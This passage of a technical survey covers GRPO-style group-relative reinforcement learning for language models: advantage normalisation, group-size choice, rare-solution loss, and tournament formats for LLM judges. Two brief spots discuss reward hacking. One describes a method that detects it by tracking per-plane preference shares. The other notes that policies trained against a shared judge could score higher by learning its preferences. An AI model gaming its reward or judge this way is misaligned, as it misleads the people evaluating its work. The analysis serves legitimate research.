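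The difference matters most when a trainer gives different prompts different group sizes. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) justifies extra responses on the grounds that variance falls at least as fast as 1/n for n responses. But under GRPO, raising the group size from four to sixteen for a prompt with a 10% success rate also raises that prompt's weight from 1.69 to 2.85. A trainer who wants only less noise would have to remove the division or correct for the change in weight.

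### The tilt as an adaptive step size

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function of p to the plain success rate. They also note that a policy flexible enough to answer every prompt perfectly would maximise all of these functions at once. For such a policy, the choice of function affects only the path of training. The choice can also affect the result if training stops early or if improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another.

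GRPO favours hard prompts less strongly than some alternatives do. Davis and Recht show that training only on a group's correct answers, and averaging their gradients, approximately maximises log p. With eight responses per group, this gives a prompt a weight of 7.7 at a success rate of 1% and 2.0 at 50%. Unlike GRPO, this method gives no extra weight to easy prompts.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to set the step size for each prompt.

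1. A gradient step is safe only if the slope does not change much along the way. Where the slope changes quickly, which mathematicians call high curvature, steps should be small.
2. In a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt, the curvature of the success rate is at most a constant times p(1 − p). It can be high when the policy solves a prompt about half the time, but it is low near 0% and 100%.
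3. A step moves the policy some distance from its starting point, so the bound must hold across that distance. Over the length of a GRPO step, the bound becomes proportional to the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)).
4. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps to prompts that can safely take them.

Ge and colleagues prove a bound on how fast training converges. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies this bound by a factor of 2.5 times the average standard deviation across prompts and steps, so the bound improves when that average is below 0.4. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor fell to 0.47. The proof assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts, but the gradients in their experiments became increasingly correlated during training. A better bound also doesn't prove that training is faster.

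The experiments support the defence under some conditions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, groups of eight and school mathematics problems, the division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy was higher with the division, by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 points on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training set, the methods' final results differed by no more than the normal variation between runs. Ge and colleagues conclude that the division helps when the remaining prompts differ in difficulty. That may be why Li and colleagues found no benefit in the mathematics test described earlier.

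If this defence is right, groups of two get none of the benefit, because every mixed pair has the same standard deviation. Groups of eight get only part of it. At a success rate of 1%, the true standard deviation is 0.10, but eight rewards that are not all equal have a standard deviation of at least 0.33.

GRPO, which keeps the division, also did better on hard prompts in Bay and Yearick's simulation. It raised the average success rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Some of this difference may arise because GRPO learns faster, since its updates are at least twice as large at the same learning rate. The prompts also shared no parameters, so progress on one could not harm performance on another.

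### Credit for correct answers to hard prompts

Another objection is to the group mean rather than the divisor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, compare the centred advantage with an ideal advantage, the reward minus the policy's true success rate p. They consider only mixed groups, since groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong produce no update.

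A mixed group must contain at least one correct answer. On a hard prompt, this makes the group mean too high on average, so the advantages are too low. By the theorem, the average error in mixed groups is negative when p is below 0.5, zero at 0.5, and positive above 0.5. The table shows the averages in mixed groups for a prompt with a 10% success rate.

| | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | Ideal |
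|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Advantage of a correct answer | +0.50 | +0.68 | +0.79 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

Correct answers to hard prompts thus get too little credit and, by symmetry, wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues also calculate how often the error occurs in groups of two to eight, assuming that success rates are spread evenly. The advantage is too low in more than 63% of cases on prompts with a success rate below 50%, in more than 78% below 25%, and in 100% below 12.5%. Below 12.5%, even one correct answer among eight puts the group mean above the true success rate.

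This finding is consistent with an estimator that is unbiased over all groups, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. At a success rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight are mixed, and their advantages are too low by an average of 0.076. In almost all the others, every answer is wrong and gets an advantage of 0, which is 0.10 above the ideal of −0.10. The two errors cancel, because 0.57 × 0.076 and 0.43 × 0.10 are both about 0.043.

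The average update is also correct up to a scale factor. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that it is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. Silent groups add nothing to the sum, so leaving them out doesn't change it. The scale factor explains nearly all of the missing credit in the table. For example, with G = 8, 7/8 of 0.90 is 0.79. With the leave-one-out baseline, a correct answer would get almost exactly 0.90 even in mixed groups. Wrong answers in mixed groups would still get too large a penalty, which makes up for the lack of any penalty when every answer is wrong.

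The result therefore doesn't show that centring neglects hard prompts. Yang and colleagues also prove that when p is below 1/G, a correct answer's advantage is still too small after dividing by the standard deviation. With eight responses and a success rate of 1%, the ideal normalised advantage of a correct answer is 9.95, but no advantage can exceed 2.65. This limit also keeps the weights in the earlier table well below those for very large groups.

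Their remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), compares each group's success rate p̂ with C, a running estimate of the policy's success rate across recent batches. It then multiplies the advantages by

- λ · exp(C − p̂) for correct answers
- λ · exp(p̂ − C) for wrong answers

where λ is a constant that the trainer chooses. If C is 0.5, λ is 1 and one of eight answers is correct, the correct answer's advantage grows by 45% and the wrong ones' shrink by 31%.

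Davis and Recht's formula also applies to this rule, and it shows that HA-DW strengthens the difficulty tilt. With the same values of C and λ, and GRPO in groups of eight, a prompt that the policy almost never or almost always solves counts 2.05 times as much as one it solves half the time, up from 1.43 times without HA-DW.

Strengthening the tilt improved results in these experiments. HA-DW raised GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 49.6% to 52.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one. It also helped when combined with DAPO. The smaller model's gain on MATH500 came mainly from the hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

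Replacing the running estimate C with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave averages between 47.8% and 48.1%, so most of the improvement came from reweighting by difficulty and did not require tracking the policy's history. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes a related change to DAPO that increases the advantages of correct answers to hard prompts.

### When an update misses a rare correct answer

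A prompt often has several correct answers, or several ways to reach the same one. In theory, all of them can gain equally. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with very large groups and the standard KL penalty, assuming that each round of training finds the exact optimum. The new policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(A(y)/β)

where A(y) is √((1 − p)/p) for every correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for every wrong one, and p is the success rate before the round. All correct answers have the same advantage, so the formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. A rare solution keeps its share of the correct answers while the total success rate rises.

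A small group may not contain the rare solution at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without including a particular rare set of correct answers. Let τ be the share of all responses that belong to this set. The probability is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that none of the G responses belongs to the rare set. The other two remove the silent groups, in which every answer is a common correct one or every answer is wrong. For a prompt with a 50% success rate and a rare solution that makes up 5% of responses, the values are:

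| Group size | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an update that misses the rare solution | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare correct solution. Groups of about four to eight most often produce an update that misses it, though the worst size depends on the prompt. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time and the rare solution makes up 1% of all responses, the probability of such an update rises from 0.16 in pairs to 0.49 in groups of eight and 0.69 in groups of 32.

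Groups of two look good here only because they produce fewer updates. In the first example, 90% of their updates miss the rare solution, compared with 66% for groups of eight. If the trainer replaced groups that produce no update, as DAPO does, groups of two would miss the rare solution more often than groups of eight.

With centring alone, the average update is the same at every group size apart from a constant factor. Small groups miss rare correct answers more often, but a rare answer that does appear makes up a larger share of the group, which offsets the misses. But if by chance the rare answer goes unsampled for several updates, its probability may fall, which makes it even less likely to appear later.

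Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with a policy that chose among 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. They also tracked what share of the initial probability of correct answers belonged to answers that had not become less likely. This share stayed high with small groups and with very large ones, but collapsed at sizes in between. The largest group had 131,072 samples, more than the number of possible answers, and Plyusov and colleagues warn against applying the exact boundaries between these ranges to language models.

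Large groups might not protect rare correct answers for every starting policy. When the policy is a table with one adjustable number per answer, a gradient step favours common answers, as described earlier. Suppose such a policy gives a common correct answer 45% of the time, a rare correct answer 5% of the time, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. A gradient step computed without sampling error then makes the rare correct answer less likely.

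### Accuracy on one attempt and on many

Researchers look for this effect in language models by comparing accuracy on a single attempt with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A policy that concentrates on a few familiar solutions can improve on pass@1 but get worse on pass@256. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math with different group sizes and tested it on six math benchmarks and three tests of other skills.

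| | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other skills, pass@1 | Other skills, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| G = 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 18.0% | 67.3% |
| G = 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 18.7% | 59.7% |
| G = 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
| G = 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 17.7% | 55.7% |
| G = 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 17.7% | 61.7% |

On mathematics, pass@1 rose steadily with group size, while pass@256 was lowest in groups of eight. The policies trained with groups of eight and sixteen had also moved furthest from a fixed set of correct solutions that were rare before training. The simulation suggested this pattern, but larger groups also used more responses per prompt, so the runs being compared did not use the same amount of compute.

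Plyusov and colleagues suggest that groups of two kept a high pass@256 because they changed the policy slowly. That can't be the whole explanation, because groups of two still achieved most of the gain in mathematics pass@1, and their mathematics pass@256 rose above its level before training. Part of the pass@1 gain may only reflect learning to respond to the prompt format. Liu and colleagues found that changing the template around each question, without any training, raised a related Qwen model's average accuracy from 0% to 38%.

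A maze experiment suggests that missing alternative solutions is not the only cause of falling pass@k either. Pass@k fell early in training even though each maze had exactly one action sequence that counted as correct. The policy must have become less likely to solve some mazes while it improved on others.

The remedy in *F-GRPO* reduces the weight of groups with many correct answers. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

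(1 − p̂)^γ

where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group and γ is usually 0.5. With this value, a group with one correct answer in eight keeps 94% of its normal weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. In very large groups, GRPO's weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) becomes 1/√p, so the method keeps the extra weight on hard prompts and removes it from easy ones.

With groups of eight, this change raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% and its pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. The higher pass@256 matches that of ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. Across three models and three training methods, pass@256 on mathematics rose by an average of 3.9 points, and pass@1 never fell. In the mazes, F-GRPO had a higher pass@1 than GRPO at every group size from 4 to 128.

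Smaller updates account for much of the gain on mathematics. As a control, Plyusov and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with the learning rate lowered to match F-GRPO's smaller average advantages. This alone raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2%, or 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained with F-GRPO. The reweighting made a larger difference on the tests of other skills, where pass@256 was 55.9% with GRPO, 57.9% with the lower learning rate and 63.3% with F-GRPO.

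Other methods preserved more of the rare solutions but had somewhat lower single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). Differential smoothing, an earlier method, reached a pass@256 of 73.8% and a pass@1 of 37.7% in mathematics. Adding a penalty for drifting from the reference model gave a pass@256 of 72.0% and a pass@1 of 37.2%.

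## Which responses are compared, and in what format

Group-relative reinforcement learning randomly samples a group of responses to each prompt from the policy and compares every response with every other in its group. It never compares responses to different prompts. With scalar rewards, these comparisons need no extra scoring, because eight scores are enough to calculate the differences between all 28 pairs by subtraction. When a judge has to read two responses side by side, each comparison takes at least one call to the judge, so the trainer has to choose which pairs to compare.

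### The cost of small blocks

Statisticians first met this problem in farming, in field trials that compare varieties of a crop. Soil varies across a field, so the experimenter divides the field into blocks of similar soil and compares varieties within each block. When a block is too small to hold every variety, the result is an *incomplete block design*. In 1936 Frank Yates worked out the balanced kind, in which every pair of varieties appears together in the same number of blocks. Herbert David's book *The Method of Paired Comparisons* covers the smallest case, two items per block. Bradley and Terry introduced their model in "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs".

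In group-relative training, the prompt plays the part of the soil and the group is the block. Suppose a reward is the sum of the prompt's general level, the response's own merit and an error with variance σ². If the trainer knew the prompt's level, one reward would measure a response's merit with variance σ². Instead, the trainer estimates the level from the other G − 1 responses. If those all have average merit, their mean adds a variance of σ²/(G − 1), and the total is

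σ² + σ²/(G − 1) = σ² / (1 − 1/G)

The factor 1 − 1/G is the *efficiency* of the design. It equals 0.5 for groups of two, 0.75 for four, 0.875 for eight and 0.94 for sixteen. At an efficiency of 0.5, an experimenter needs twice as many observations as at an efficiency of 1 to reach the same precision.

Field trials are slightly more efficient than this, because the same varieties appear in many blocks, which makes it easier to estimate how good each block is. With t varieties, the efficiency of a balanced design is (1 − 1/G)/(1 − 1/t), so nine varieties in blocks of three give 0.75 instead of 0.67. A language model rarely writes the same response twice, so t is very large and the efficiency falls to about 1 − 1/G.

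Centring shrinks advantages by this same factor compared with the leave-one-out baseline. A larger learning rate makes up for the shrinkage but can't recover the lost precision. Where rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the direction of the update, the noise variance per response is 1/(1 − 1/G) times what it would be with a known baseline, which is twice as much in pairs but only 14% more in groups of eight.

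### Five tournament formats

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained agents to plan trips with maps and search tools. No program can check whether a travel plan is good, so a judge model compared two attempts at a time, reading the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer. It scored each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the trainer added the scores. Zhang and colleagues tried five formats for a group of N responses:

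- *All-play-all*: every response meets every other, and the share of matches won determines the ranking.
- *Anchor*: the policy writes one response by always choosing the most likely next token. Each of the others meets only this anchor, and the judge's scores in those matches determine the ranking.
- *Seeded single elimination*: the anchor matches produce a provisional ranking. A knockout then pairs the top seed with the bottom one, the second with the second from bottom, and so on. Responses that survive longer rank higher, and accumulated scores separate those that go out in the same round.
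- *Double elimination*: a response goes out only after two defeats. The first-round draw is random.
- *Swiss system*: nobody goes out. In each of about log₂N rounds, responses with the same record meet. Total wins decide the ranking, and the wins of past opponents break ties.

Whatever the format, the trainer converts the ranking into evenly spaced rewards and normalises them. In a group of eight, the top four responses get advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the bottom four get −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. With only two responses, every format compares the same pair.

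The table shows the number of matches, each of which needs two calls to the judge. The last column shows how often judges preferred the agent's plans, after training with groups of eight, to reference plans from strong closed models. Before training, the rate was 16.4%.

| Format | Matches | N = 8 | N = 16 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-play-all | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
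| Double elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | (N/2) log₂N | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Anchor | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout ranks responses almost as accurately as all-play-all with half the matches. The trained agents' results are indirect evidence for this. The test had 250 queries, so sampling error alone could be about 3 points. The seeded knockout's lead over the two formats with the fewest matches, Swiss and the anchor, also comes entirely from one of the five tasks, searching for nearby places, where it won 69.9% against 43.0% for Swiss and 41.3% for the anchor. On the other four tasks it averaged 23.2%, slightly below Swiss at 24.6% and the anchor at 24.4%.

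Simulations of sports tournaments rank the formats differently. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated events with 32 players of known strength. For a given number of matches, the Swiss system reproduced the true ranking best, especially below the top places. Seeding helped little unless the organiser already knew the ranking unrealistically well. ArenaRL bases its seeds on fresh matches among the actual entrants rather than on past form, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, *Tournament design* (2024), a review, cites earlier studies that found the Swiss system rather weak at identifying the true ranking.

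Training needs the whole ranking, because every response gets an advantage. A knockout tournament finds a winner with few comparisons but gives little information about how the others rank. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (2016) finds that even when the stronger player always wins, single elimination reliably identifies only first place, seeded double elimination only the top four, and all-play-all the full ranking.

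Another reason the anchor format is imprecise is that it takes two matches to compare two responses. If each match measures the gap between its two responses with an independent error of variance v, the comparison through the anchor has a variance of 2v. All-play-all among eight responses reduces this to v/4, so four times as many matches give eight times the precision. The gain disappears if the errors are not independent, as when a judge overrates a response for its confident tone in all seven of its matches.

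### How one early upset spreads

Without seeding, a knockout can misplace good responses even when the judge is always right. In a random draw of eight, the two best responses meet before the final with probability 3/7, and in the first round with probability 1/7. If they meet in the first round, the second-best finishes fifth at best and gets an advantage of −0.22 or lower, although its quality merits +1.09. Accurate seeding puts the two in opposite halves of the draw, so they can meet only in the final.

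Seeding doesn't protect against a wrong verdict. If the best response loses its first match to the weakest, it finishes fifth at best. The weakest reaches the last four, so its advantage is at least +0.22 instead of −1.53. Another response also gains, because it reaches the final without beating the best one. In all-play-all, the same mistake takes one win out of seven from the best response, which leaves it level with the second-best and the weakest level with the seventh.

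Running several knockout tournaments, each with a new random draw, also reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky draw. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. It compared eight reports per prompt, gave a report one point for each win, and added up each report's points across the tournaments before normalising the totals.

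This format also changes how training divides credit. Even with a perfect judge, the best response wins three matches in every knockout, but the second-best wins only 1.43 on average because it sometimes meets the best one early. After many knockouts, the advantages approach these values:

| True rank in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-play-all | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
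| Many random knockouts | +2.32 | +0.61 | +0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |

Like the winner-take-all contests described earlier, knockout points therefore favour policies that occasionally produce the best response in the group. ArenaRL avoids this by converting the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards.

The training results don't show which division of credit is better. The table gives scores on a benchmark of research reports after one and two passes through the training prompts.

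| Reward | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, scores from a rubric | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, scores from a rubric | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All-play-all win rates | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One random knockout | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight | 47.0 | 53.8 |

More knockouts should give a more accurate ranking, but the scores rise and fall with no clear pattern as their number increases. Most of the results come from a single training run, so gaps of several points may be chance. The same model served as judge in training and on the benchmark, so policies could score higher by learning its preferences.

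### Judges that contradict themselves

A tournament assumes that the judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare three models' answers to the same instruction in pairs, and counted how often the three verdicts were inconsistent, for example by forming a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 23%.

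Both judges are old. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six smaller, mostly newer judges on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of the triples for every judge. Most inconsistencies involved ties, where a judge could not separate A from B or B from C but did separate A from C. One would expect this from a judge that cannot detect small differences.

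Order effects were much more common than cycles. Five of the six judges gave the same verdict in both orders for only 73% to 84% of pairs, and Gemma-3-4B did so for 22% of school-text pairs and 34% of essay pairs. Verdicts changed more often when the two texts were similar in quality. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the school-text pairs that were furthest apart in quality and on 66% of the closest pairs. When its verdict changed, it had nearly always chosen the text shown first in school-text pairs and the text shown second in essay pairs, so a fixed adjustment could not correct for the bias.

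Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm, because distant pairs determine most of a ranking. This is less reassuring in training, where all the responses in a group come from the same policy. Most pairs may therefore be close, and normalisation still turns their small differences into full-sized advantages.

Judging both orders helps most in a group of two. If the verdict depends only on position, a single call in random order still produces advantages of +1 and −1. Calling the judge once in each order produces contradictory verdicts, so the responses tie and both advantages are zero. The average update is the same, but judging both orders avoids the added noise.

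When a cycle does occur, its effect depends on the format. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. In all-play-all, A, B and C each win two matches and tie, although a rule that requires a strict ranking must still separate them arbitrarily. If A is the anchor, C comes out above A and B below it, even though B beats C. In a knockout, the draw determines the winner:

| First round | Winner |
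|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | C |
| A–D and B–C | A |
| A–C and B–D | B |

In the first of these draws, C still wins under both double elimination and the Swiss system, by beating D and A without meeting B.

Xu and colleagues likewise found that their ranking of 20 language models depended on which model served as the anchor. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. A scheme inspired by Swiss-system tournaments did almost as well with less computation. But these rankings average over many instructions, and a training group has only one prompt.

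### Several dimensions of preference

General Preference Reinforcement Learning, the method from Umer and colleagues described earlier, plays an all-play-all tournament without a judge call for every match. Its preference model reads each response once and turns it into an arrow in each of three planes. If two responses have arrows (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) in one plane, the first scores

a₂b₁ − a₁b₂

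against the second, and the second scores the negative of that against the first. Eight readings therefore give all 28 results in each plane, as with scalar scoring, but the results can form a cycle.

A response's average result against the rest of its group is found by applying the formula above to its own arrow and the sum of all the arrows, then dividing by G − 1. In a balanced cycle the arrows sum to zero, so every advantage is zero. If the cycle is slightly unbalanced, the averages are small but unequal, and normalisation scales them up to advantages of the usual size.

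Umer and colleagues describe the three planes as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The trainer normalises each plane separately, so a group of two becomes a weighted vote in which each plane contributes +1 or −1 times a weight that depends on the prompt. If all the weights are 1, a response that wins in every plane gets +3 and one that wins in two gets +1, so even a pair keeps some information about how clear the win was.

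Most of the method's advantage seems to come from keeping these aspects separate. With one plane, which can already represent a cycle, its win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.2%, only 2.3 points above GRPO's. It rose to 51.9% with two planes and 56.5% with three, then fell slightly to 55.7% with six. Normalising all three planes together lowered the three-plane win rate to 52.3% and lengthened the average answer from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens, because the plane with the largest scores could dominate.

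The separate scores also help detect reward hacking. The trainer tracks how much of the variation between responses comes from each plane. If the shares move too far from their starting values, it reduces the weight of any plane whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the reference model. This correction added 3.7 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five. Groups larger than eight brought no further gain. The experiments used only one set of preference data, so three planes may not be the best number elsewhere, and the method can't correct for a bias that the preference model has in every plane.

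### Comparing side by side or scoring alone

Direct comparison should help most when scalar scores are too coarse to separate similar responses. Zhang and colleagues found that as their agent improved, its scores fell into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Repeated scores for the same attempt then varied about as much as scores for different attempts. Trained with groups of sixteen and the seeded knockout, their agent won 41.8% of travel comparisons. With GRPO on scalar scores, its win rate stayed at the initial 16.4%.

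That comparison overstates the benefit of the format, because the scalar judge saw only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also saw how the agent reached it. The methods in *Tournament-GRPO* shared a judge but turned its feedback into rewards differently, and scalar scoring with GDPO matched all-play-all after two passes. As in *Pref-GRPO*, some of the apparent gain from comparing responses may come from a better-informed judge.

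Training time depends on more than the number of calls. In *Tournament-GRPO*, scalar scoring took eight calls per prompt and an average of 11 hours of training, while one knockout took seven calls per prompt and 60 hours. Four knockouts took 28 calls and 73 hours, and all-play-all, also with 28 calls, took 89 hours. Knockouts may be slow partly because their later rounds have to wait for the earlier ones, but that can't explain why all-play-all was slowest.

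The two formats also test different skills. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, ranked the same judges once by how well they compared two conversations and once by how well they scored a single one. The rankings agreed only broadly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge chosen for its accuracy in one format may therefore not be the best choice for the other.

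Scoring responses one at a time doesn't remove order effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores affects which score a judge chooses. If this effect raises every score in a group equally, subtracting the group mean removes it, whereas an order effect in a direct comparison favours one response over the other. Neither format removes a steady preference for long or confident answers, and using a larger group only makes the measurement of that preference more precise.

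A trainer can limit the damage by restricting which responses the judge compares. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents whose reward was 1 if their patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The policy itself judged pairs of attempts that had the same test result. A Bradley–Terry model converted these judgments into a small extra reward, limited so that every passing attempt still received a higher total reward than every failing one.

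In the main experiments, only failed attempts received this extra reward, which ranged from −0.15 to +0.15. The judge, unlike the agent, also saw a correct patch. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 34.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 34.4% to 35.5% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Random extra rewards of the same size did not reproduce the gains.

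The limits protect the test result only when a group contains both passes and failures. If every attempt fails, the judge's verdicts alone determine the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation would scale those advantages up to full size, as with the brevity bonus described earlier.

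## How large a group to draw from a fixed budget

With a budget of 512 responses per update, a trainer could draw two responses to each of 256 prompts, or sixteen to each of 32. Larger groups give a better baseline for each prompt but cover fewer prompts. Many published comparisons of group sizes let the total number of responses grow with the group size, which is one reason their results disagree.

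### A formula for the best size

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues used their decomposition of the noise to work out which group size gives the most accurate update for a fixed number of responses. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* refined the result in November. For B prompts with G responses each, the leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the expected squared error of the update is

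c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

The three constants measure different sources of error:

- c₁ is the variation in the true gradient from one prompt to another. Only more prompts reduce this error.
- c₂ is the noise that would remain among responses to one prompt if the trainer knew the policy's expected reward on it.
- c₃ is the extra noise from estimating that expected reward from the other responses in the group.

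With a budget of N responses, B equals N/G, and the error becomes

(c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1)) / N

As G grows, the first term rises because the update covers fewer prompts, and the last term falls because the baseline improves. The derivative is zero when c₁ = c₃/(G − 1)², so the best group size is

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

The budget N divides the whole expression, so it changes the error but not the group size that minimizes it. A trainer whose budget doubles should therefore use twice as many prompts and keep the same group size. By definition, c₃ is at least as large as c₁, so the formula never gives a group size below 2.

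A group that is too small adds more error than one that is too large by the same amount. The excess error is c₁(G − G*)²/((G − 1)N), so if the best size G* is 18, a group of 8 has almost four times the excess error of a group of 28.

Zhou and colleagues give a slightly different formula, √(c₃/c₁), and apply it to the final policy as well as to a single update. They show that the same group size minimises an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, even if the trainer fixes the total number of responses for the run, so that smaller groups allow more updates. Their proof assumes that the gradient is close to zero only when the policy is close to the best. That assumption fails on a prompt the policy almost never solves, because the gradient there is tiny even though the policy is far from its best.

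### What the ratio is in practice

*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* measured the constants on five tasks after 150 training steps, using very large samples and the gradients of the last four of the model's 28 layers. Three tasks were synthetic puzzles, and the other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and DAPO-Math-17k, a harder set. The ratio c₃/c₁ ranged from 7 to 507. The table shows the best group size that each ratio implies, and how much larger the squared error would be at other sizes with the same total number of responses.

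| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best size | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | +19% | 0% | +19% | +73% | +187% | +418% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | +47% | +4% | +1% | +16% | +54% | +133% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | +49% | +6% | 0% | +8% | +33% | +87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18.1 | +73% | +19% | +4% | 0% | +2% | +10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 23.5 | +78% | +21% | +6% | +1% | 0% | +4% |

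On the two mathematics sets, any group size from 8 to 64 is within about 10% of the best, so the usual choices of 8 and 16 are close to optimal there. Groups of two would need about 75% more responses to give an equally accurate update. That is slightly less than the doubling the block-efficiency formula predicts, because groups of two also cover more prompts.

Wu and colleagues argue in *It Takes Two* that the noise in an update depends on the total number of responses in the batch, so a trainer can make up for smaller groups by adding prompts. Their proof treats every response as an independent sample with its own gradient, which leaves out the noise from the shared baseline. Adding prompts does reduce the noise, but in these figures 256 groups of two are still noisier than 32 groups of sixteen on both mathematics sets.

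### Estimating the ratio during training

The best group size also changes as the policy learns. Zhou and colleagues call the optimum universal because it doesn't depend on the budget or the number of updates, but they define the constants by their worst case over all policies. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* finds that the best size differs between checkpoints of the same run, and that the size chosen at the start tends to be too large later, so its method re-estimates the ratio at steps 0, 25 and 50, then every 50 steps.

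Each estimate uses a pilot sample, separate from the responses used in the update. In the largest experiment, the pilot had 32 prompts with 32 responses each, four times as many responses as an ordinary update. The difficulty is that c₁ is small compared with the noise. An obvious way to estimate it is to compute a gradient for each prompt and measure how much the gradients vary. But each prompt's gradient contains noise from its own responses, and this noise looks like variation between prompts. It inflates the estimate on average by

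c₂/g + c₃/(g(g − 1))

where g is the number of responses per prompt in the pilot. With the constants measured on GSM8K and g = 32, the estimate of c₁ would be about eleven times too large, and the formula would choose a group of about 6 instead of 18.

Subtracting this expected excess removes the bias but creates a different problem. When c₁ is small, the corrected estimate can easily be zero or negative, and the rule then chooses the largest group allowed. The method's remedy is to choose the size that minimises a pessimistic estimate of the error:

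G · max(ĉ₁, 0) + ĉ₃/(G − 1) + 1.28 · s(G)

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₃ are the corrected estimates, and s(G) is the standard error of the estimated error at size G. Uncertainty about c₁ contributes to s(G) in proportion to G, so the last term mostly penalises large groups.

In 27 of 30 combinations of pilot size, this rule gave more accurate updates on average than either simpler estimator. The pilots took 7% to 10% of the training time.

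### Training with the number of responses held fixed

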